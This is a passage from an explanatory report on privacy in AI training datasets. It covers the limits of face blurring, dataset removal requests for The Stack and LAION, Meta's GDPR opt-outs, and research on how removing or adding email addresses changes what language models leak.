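Most of these experiments measure utility, not whether a model trained on obscured images learns less about the people in them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) examines this in 12 image classifiers trained on the blurred version of ImageNet and their counterparts trained on the original. A program described what individual neurons, the small processing units in a model, responded to. Researchers then inspected every neuron whose description mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth.

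The models trained on original images had 213 neurons that responded selectively to human faces, compared with 142 in the models trained on blurred images. Blurring therefore reduced the number by only a third. Some of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

The models may have learned about faces from those the annotators missed, or from the blurred faces themselves, which keep their outline and colouring. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Hong and colleagues note that models trained on the blurred version of CommonPool could also still classify people's race and gender far better than chance. CommonPool's curators suggest that these models may have used information outside the face or learned from missed faces.

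Detecting a face in a picture is different from identifying the person. An image-text model learns by matching each picture to its own caption among many others. If a portrait captioned "Marta Lind, accountant" appears on several sites, the model could learn to link her face with her name. Blurring the face should weaken that link, because the model could connect her name only with her hair, clothes and background.

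None of the experiments described here directly tests whether blurring faces stops models from naming people. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A good test would use a matched pair of image-text models, as the Hubble project did for text, and ask both to name people in new, unobscured photos.

*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether obscuring a picture protects it when a user shows it to an online model. The model's answers had a leakage score of 10% or less for 90% of the blurred inputs and 86% of the partly covered ones. These results are useful to someone uploading a photo, but they don't measure what the model learned in training.

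### What face tools miss

Even perfect face blurring would leave other details that could identify Marta. Each needs a different tool.

| What remains | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the caption | A text detector | It misses some names |
| A document, badge or screen | Text recognition followed by a text detector | It cannot flag words it fails to read |
| A number plate | A detector trained on plates | Distant plates are very small |
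| Clothing or a uniform | A generator that replaces the whole person | It is slow and changes the picture |
| A house, street or shop sign | A model that judges the whole scene | It is slow and misses a lot |
| Location tags in the file | A program that deletes metadata | It leaves visible clues to the place |

Location tags are the easiest to remove, because a program can delete all the hidden fields without analysing the picture. There is little reason to keep a photo's coordinates in most image-text datasets. Captions are harder to handle, because the model learns from them. A curator could keep the useful part by replacing "Marta Lind, accountant" with "an accountant", but only if the detector recognised the name.

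Face blurring is not enough for pictures of documents. On a passport, it would hide the portrait but leave the name, number and date of birth readable. *According to Me* (2026), which describes a dataset of personal photos, videos and emails, shows how much work thorough cleaning takes. A model first sorted the images into safe, sensitive and private, and only the safe ones went on to automatic face blurring. People then reviewed every image and video frame, blurring faces that the detector had missed and hiding barcodes and text such as names on conference badges, ticket numbers and computer screens. Curators of a web-scale dataset could copy the automatic steps but not the human review.

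#### Clothing and setting

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a footballer whose face is blacked out but whose shirt still shows the team and number. Their privacy tests don't cover this kind of clue. Similarly, if Marta were photographed in a Calder Sugar jacket outside the refinery, a colleague might recognise her from her build and hair even with her face obscured.

A photo's setting can also reveal where someone lives. Aufschläger and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model placed 99% of users' photos in the right metropolitan area, using clues such as architecture and street layout. When the model could search the web and zoom in, its median error was 1.09 km for photos of people at private homes.

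Aufschläger and colleagues built a system to remove such clues from street photos. It detects each person and has a vision-language model describe the pose and build. An image generator then draws a new person in the same position with randomly chosen clothing colours. A separate detector finds number plates and accepts even weak matches to miss as few as possible. Finally, a group of AI agents looks for other identifying details, replaces them and checks the result up to three times.

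To test the replacement of people, the researchers trained a program to match photos of the same person and gave it clear photos to compare with the altered ones. Its first choice was correct 62.4% of the time before the replacement and 16.9% afterwards. Heavy blurring reduced the rate further, to 9.4%, but the researchers had trained the program only on clear photos. One trained on blurred photos might do considerably better, as the classifiers did with blurred digits.

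In 1,525 street photos, the agents found 1,107 details that the person and plate detectors had not. These included 635 vehicle markings, 418 signs or other pieces of text, and some windows with a view into a room. Nobody checked these details against human judgment, so it is unclear how many were identifying. On a different set of images with hand-marked private regions, the system found 26% of the private area, with 53% precision. A conventional detector trained on similar images found 78%, with 81% precision.

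Some of the system's design choices could leave people identifiable. It blurs number plates, but Mahloujifar and colleagues recovered most of the characters from lightly blurred plates. The blur here may be heavier relative to the size of small, distant plates. The system also leaves traffic signs visible because they contain public information, but a road sign can help someone work out where a photo was taken.

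Processing each photo took 133.5 seconds on a machine with two powerful GPUs. At that speed, one such machine would need about 54,000 years to process CommonPool. The method could suit a company releasing a few thousand street photos, but a curator with billions of images has time only for fast detectors, simple obscuring and the removal of whole categories of pictures.

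## Removing a person's data on request

Automatic cleaning leaves some personal data in any large dataset, so people may ask the curator to delete theirs. They would first have to learn that the dataset contains their data and show that it is about them. The curator would then have to find every copy and issue a new version, and developers would have to retrain any model trained on the old one. Requests can fail at each of these steps.

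### Learning that the data is there

Few people hear that a dataset includes their data. The GDPR normally requires an organisation that collects personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned. But the organisation can publish a general notice instead if contacting them would take disproportionate effort, as Hong and colleagues explain. Marta would have to suspect that her résumé was in a dataset and then search for it.

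Some image datasets have had search tools to help people find and remove their data. The German nonprofit LAION built LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5 billion captioned images that overlaps heavily with CommonPool. Its curators pointed people to CLIP retrieval, a website where anyone could search the images by typing a description. The website no longer works, though people with the technical skill can still run its code. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, works with a tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people search for their data and remove it.

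A search for "Marta Lind" might find a portrait captioned with her name but miss a scanned letter captioned "page 2". These search tools also make exposure worse, because a stranger can run the same search. Hong and colleagues warn that attackers could use CLIP retrieval to collect information about people.

### Proving the link

A removal request is easiest to verify when the data belongs to an online account. The Stack is a dataset of code copied from GitHub, a website where programmers store projects in folders called repositories. BigCode, the research collaboration behind The Stack, launched a search tool called "Am I in The Stack" on 15 November 2022, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). Programmers can use it to check whether the dataset includes any of their repositories.

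*The Stack* (2022) describes the first version of the process, in which programmers sent BigCode their GitHub username and email address, then posted a request in a private repository. BigCode later simplified this. The search tool now drafts a request for the programmer to post on GitHub, and BigCode checks that the person asking owns the repositories.

Letting only owners opt out works poorly for people who contributed to a project that someone else controls. In a forum post titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the software project NixOS objected to having their work in the dataset but could not opt out on the organisation's behalf, and had to ask someone with more authority to do it.

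The process is even less suited to people whom the code only mentions. If a former colleague uploaded a payroll script with Marta's email address in a comment, Marta could not opt the script out because she does not own it. According to The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, BigCode also accepts emails about specific personal data, but Marta would first need to know about the script.

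Photos are seldom linked to an account that proves who is in them. A curator could ask Marta for a copy of the picture and search for matching files. But to get an old photo removed, Marta might then have to send a stranger a clear photo of herself, and perhaps proof of identity.

### Finding every copy

Someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". LAION distributes links and captions, so it could not have deleted the image file, but deleting the row with the link and caption would have kept the picture out of later downloads.

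LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material, and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. LAION has also published an email address for requests to take down personal data.

Asking the hosting website to delete a file is still worthwhile, because deletion stops anyone from downloading the file through that link. Deletion doesn't affect copies on other websites, such as the copied military document in the CommonPool audit, and the caption and dead link stay in the dataset. A thorough request therefore has to go to the curator and every host, and the person asking usually has to find the hosts.

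Code has the same problem. When several repositories contain an identical file, The Stack lists only the alphabetically first repository, according to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. A programmer's file could therefore be in the dataset under somebody else's name.

The newest version, The Stack v3, covers 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025 and makes copies easier to trace. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* explains that the full dataset stores each distinct file once, lists every repository that contains it and labels groups of near-duplicates. A curator could use these records to find all the copies of a file that someone wants removed.

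However, the stated policy is to remove the repositories that opted out, which may not cover copies in other repositories. The smaller version for training keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring repositories that more users have starred. If a popular project had copied Marta's file, the dataset might contain only that copy, and opting out her own repository would not remove it.

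Hugging Face also masked names, email addresses, passwords and keys in the training version but not in the full one. A detector might therefore have removed Marta's email address from her colleague's script in the training version, while the full version still showed it.

### How many people ask

Some of the few published figures on removal requests are for The Stack. They come from Ben Allal and colleagues, The Turing Way, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on BigCode's later code model.

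| Model in preparation | People or organisations | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, October 2022 | 9 | 299, of which 138 were in the dataset |
| StarCoder, 2023 | 44 | Not given |
| StarCoder2, November 2023 | 91 | 1,561 |

The other 161 repositories in the first row had no permissive licence, so BigCode had already left them out. For StarCoder2, BigCode removed 22,066 files in response to requests, about one for every 30,000 of the 654 million files it had scanned for malware. By one count, the queue on GitHub later passed 1,700 requests.

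These numbers are too small to have much effect on a model's overall performance, but they are not evidence that other programmers agreed to the use of their code. BigCode announced the StarCoder2 deadline on the social network X, and many programmers probably never saw it. Requests are also unusually easy to make for The Stack, because the dataset is public, there is a search tool and its users understand the technology. A typical person whose data is in a web crawl has none of these advantages.

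### New versions and old copies

A request has no effect until the curator issues a new version of the dataset. BigCode's *The Stack* describes a plan to release one every three months. Version 1.2 included removals requested by 9 February 2023, but the next update, version 1.3, included those requested before 29 July 2026. Someone who missed the version 1.2 cutoff by a day waited almost three and a half years for removal from that series.

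Version 1.3 also removed repositories whose owners were no longer on GitHub. This protects people who deleted their accounts and might have struggled to prove ownership. By contrast, the Apertus curators treated a website's missing robots.txt file as permission. A web curator could apply BigCode's rule by dropping pages that have gone offline, but this would also remove many pages whose owners had no objection.

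People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, according to The Turing Way. After BigCode removes data, its terms require users to replace their old copies with the newest usable version, and it promises to email them when that version changes. This is better than publishing a correction and hoping users notice, but BigCode cannot check what remains on a company's private servers.

*Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face by a programmer called arborelia, describes how removal can fail even on the curator's own platform. The search tool reported that version 2.1 of the dataset no longer contained arborelia's code. But Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained it, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that version.

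Curators who build on someone else's archive may never hear about removal requests sent to that archive. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the legal opt-out requests it had received because many users of its data did not know about them. Those requests came from publishers, but a request from one person would be harder to publish without drawing attention to the data they wanted removed.

### Objecting before training

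A person can avoid many of these problems by objecting before a company trains on their data. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing that relies on legitimate interest, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Meta relies on legitimate interest to train AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Meta paused its plans to train AI on users' data in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU. In April 2025 it announced that it would start training on adults' public posts and their conversations with its AI assistant. It notified users and gave them a form for objecting. In May the regulator said that Meta had improved its plans, including by making the form easier to use, and asked the company to report on how well its safeguards worked.

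A German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta's training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected its application on 23 May 2025. In a preliminary ruling, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and noted that users could object or make their posts private. Hamburg's privacy regulator then dropped its own urgent proceedings. The objection form was therefore important to the legal case for the training.

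Even if a user objects to Meta training AI on their posts, Meta can still process a photo of them that a friend posts publicly, or a post that mentions their name. Objecting after training has begun can keep the user's posts out of later training runs, but it does not change a model already trained on them.

Chatbot training settings have a similar limit. Many AI tools collect users' interactions by default to improve their products, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Turning off training generally affects only future data. It also applies only to the user's own account, so if a recruiter pastes Marta's résumé into a chatbot, the recruiter's setting determines whether the chatbot's developer may train on it.

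### When one person's removal exposes another

Even if the curator deletes every copy of a person's data and the developer retrains the model, other people's data may become easier to extract. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested this with email addresses from the Enron emails. They inserted each address exactly once into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned language models on the result. The main model was GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

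To look for leaks, the team gave the model 25,000 prompts of ten tokens each, taken from random web pages. The model generated up to 256 tokens per prompt, and a program searched the output for addresses from the training data. This imitated an attacker who knew nothing about the people involved and would accept anybody's address. Before fine-tuning, the team had checked that the same prompts did not already produce those addresses.

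#### Removing addresses

The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, then fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The same prompts produced a new set of addresses. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the process until the prompts produced no more, which took four rounds. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in image classifiers, known as the onion effect because removing one layer of memorised data exposes another.

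Borkar and colleagues think the newly exposed people's addresses were already close to being extractable. They measured the first model's perplexity on each address, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Addresses that appeared only after a removal had low perplexity, much like those in the first layer, and lower than addresses that never appeared.

The effect may have looked more abrupt because the model in the removal experiment always picked the most probable next token. Suppose that, after a certain prompt, it gives Anna's address a probability of 30% and Marta's 28%. The test would show only Anna's. If retraining without Anna's address moved Marta's into first place, Marta's would count as a new leak, even though users could already have obtained it if the model sampled its answers.

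When the team deleted a random 10% of the addresses, whether or not they had leaked, the retrained model again revealed some that the original had not. A developer who processes ordinary removal requests could therefore expose other people's data, even if nobody had extracted the data of those who asked.

Some addresses might appear or disappear by chance, because graphics processors can produce slightly different results even with the same data, order and starting weights. As a control, the researchers trained five new models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, for both kinds of removal, the models trained after a removal revealed more different addresses than the controls did.

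The control makes chance variation between identical runs an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't fully show that the missing addresses themselves were responsible. The team joined all the text and cut it into blocks of 128 tokens, so deleting an address would probably shift the text in later blocks. Deleting the same number of harmless words would test whether any small change to the data has the same effect.

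#### Adding addresses

In another experiment, the team fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses. The first model's data contained 10% of the addresses, the second's contained those plus another 10%, and so on, so the researchers could track the same people as others were added. The models in this experiment sampled each token from the 40 most probable.

The model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. Adding more people's data would be expected to produce more leaks, but the addresses already in the smaller dataset also became more exposed. The larger dataset exposed more of these existing addresses in 41 of 45 comparisons between models, and in the most extreme case their extraction rose about 7.5 times.

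Borkar and colleagues calculate that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times, but this overstates the certainty because the 45 comparisons reuse the same ten models and so are not independent. The trend is still clear for sampled output. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, which gives each memorised address more chances to appear.

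#### Later training

Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text, an effect they call assisted memorisation. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of its training and tested each copy. Up to a third of the memorised addresses could not be extracted just after the model trained on them but could be extracted later. The effect also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and it was weaker in the smaller versions of GPT-2.

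Further training seems to make an address the model has already seen easier to extract when the new text resembles it. For example, if a model has seen john.mccarthy@gmail.com, training it on text about other people called John or McCarthy could have this effect. Overlapping pairs of tokens in the later training data were the strongest predictor of which addresses would appear.

To test the cause, the team deleted later text that contained names from the affected addresses and repeated that stage of training. Of 177 addresses that had appeared through assisted memorisation, 167 no longer did. Some would probably have disappeared after any change to the data, though. In a separate test with four addresses, when the team replaced the later text with entirely new text, the addresses were extractable in only 36% of trials. The 94% that disappeared after the targeted deletion should therefore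 be compared with the roughly 64% that might have disappeared anyway, a figure based on only four addresses.

A developer might fail to extract Marta's address today, but fine-tuning the model on customer emails that mention several other people named Lind could make the address extractable later. After fine-tuning, the developer would have to test the model again for data from its earlier training as well as for the new emails.

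#### How far the findings apply

All these results concern email addresses, which share names and domains in ways that phone numbers and illnesses do not. The experiments fine-tuned models of at most 8 billion parameters on small datasets with addresses inserted throughout. In web-scale pretraining, removing one person's data would probably have much less effect on everyone else, though none of these experiments removed only one person's data.

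The findings also don't justify refusing a request. The people in the second layer were already at risk, and keeping Anna's address in the data to hide Marta's would protect neither of them reliably. The results do undermine extracting whatever a model leaks, deleting only that and declaring the rest safe. If a developer doesn't need email addresses, masking every address a detector can find is better than deleting them layer by layer.

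### How to test a removal

After removing Marta's data, the developer should test for exposure of the remaining people's data as well as hers. It could give the old and new models the same prompts, count the remaining people whose data appears in each model's output, and list those whose data appears only in the new model's output. Retraining several models on the unchanged data would show how much this list varies by chance. If 12 people are newly exposed after the removal and 10 after retraining on unchanged data, the removal accounts for only about two.

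The developer should also sample many answers to each prompt. Borkar and colleagues extracted up to 800 times as many addresses by sampling as by always taking the most probable token. Their models that revealed nothing after four rounds of removal might therefore have revealed something under sampling or with different prompts.

If the model still outputs Marta's address, the curator may have missed a copy, or the model may have guessed it. A control model trained without her data could help distinguish the two, but only if the curator had found every copy.

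### Editing a model to forget

Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so developers could collect requests and remove the data before the next training run. The old model would remain in use until then. Researchers have proposed a quicker alternative, machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights to reduce the influence of particular data.

Retraining a model from scratch without a person's record gives stronger assurance of removal than editing the existing model, because the retrained model never learns from that record. In the existing model, the record's effects may be spread across many weights that also hold useful knowledge. An edit could stop the model from revealing a fact about the person in answer to one question but not another.

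Studies cited by Borkar and colleagues found that unlearning can also strengthen membership inference attacks, including attacks on people who never asked for removal. An attacker who has both the old and new models may also be able to tell from their differences whose data the developer removed. Borkar and colleagues tested only full retraining from the original model, so it is unknown whether approximate unlearning would expose the same second layer of addresses.
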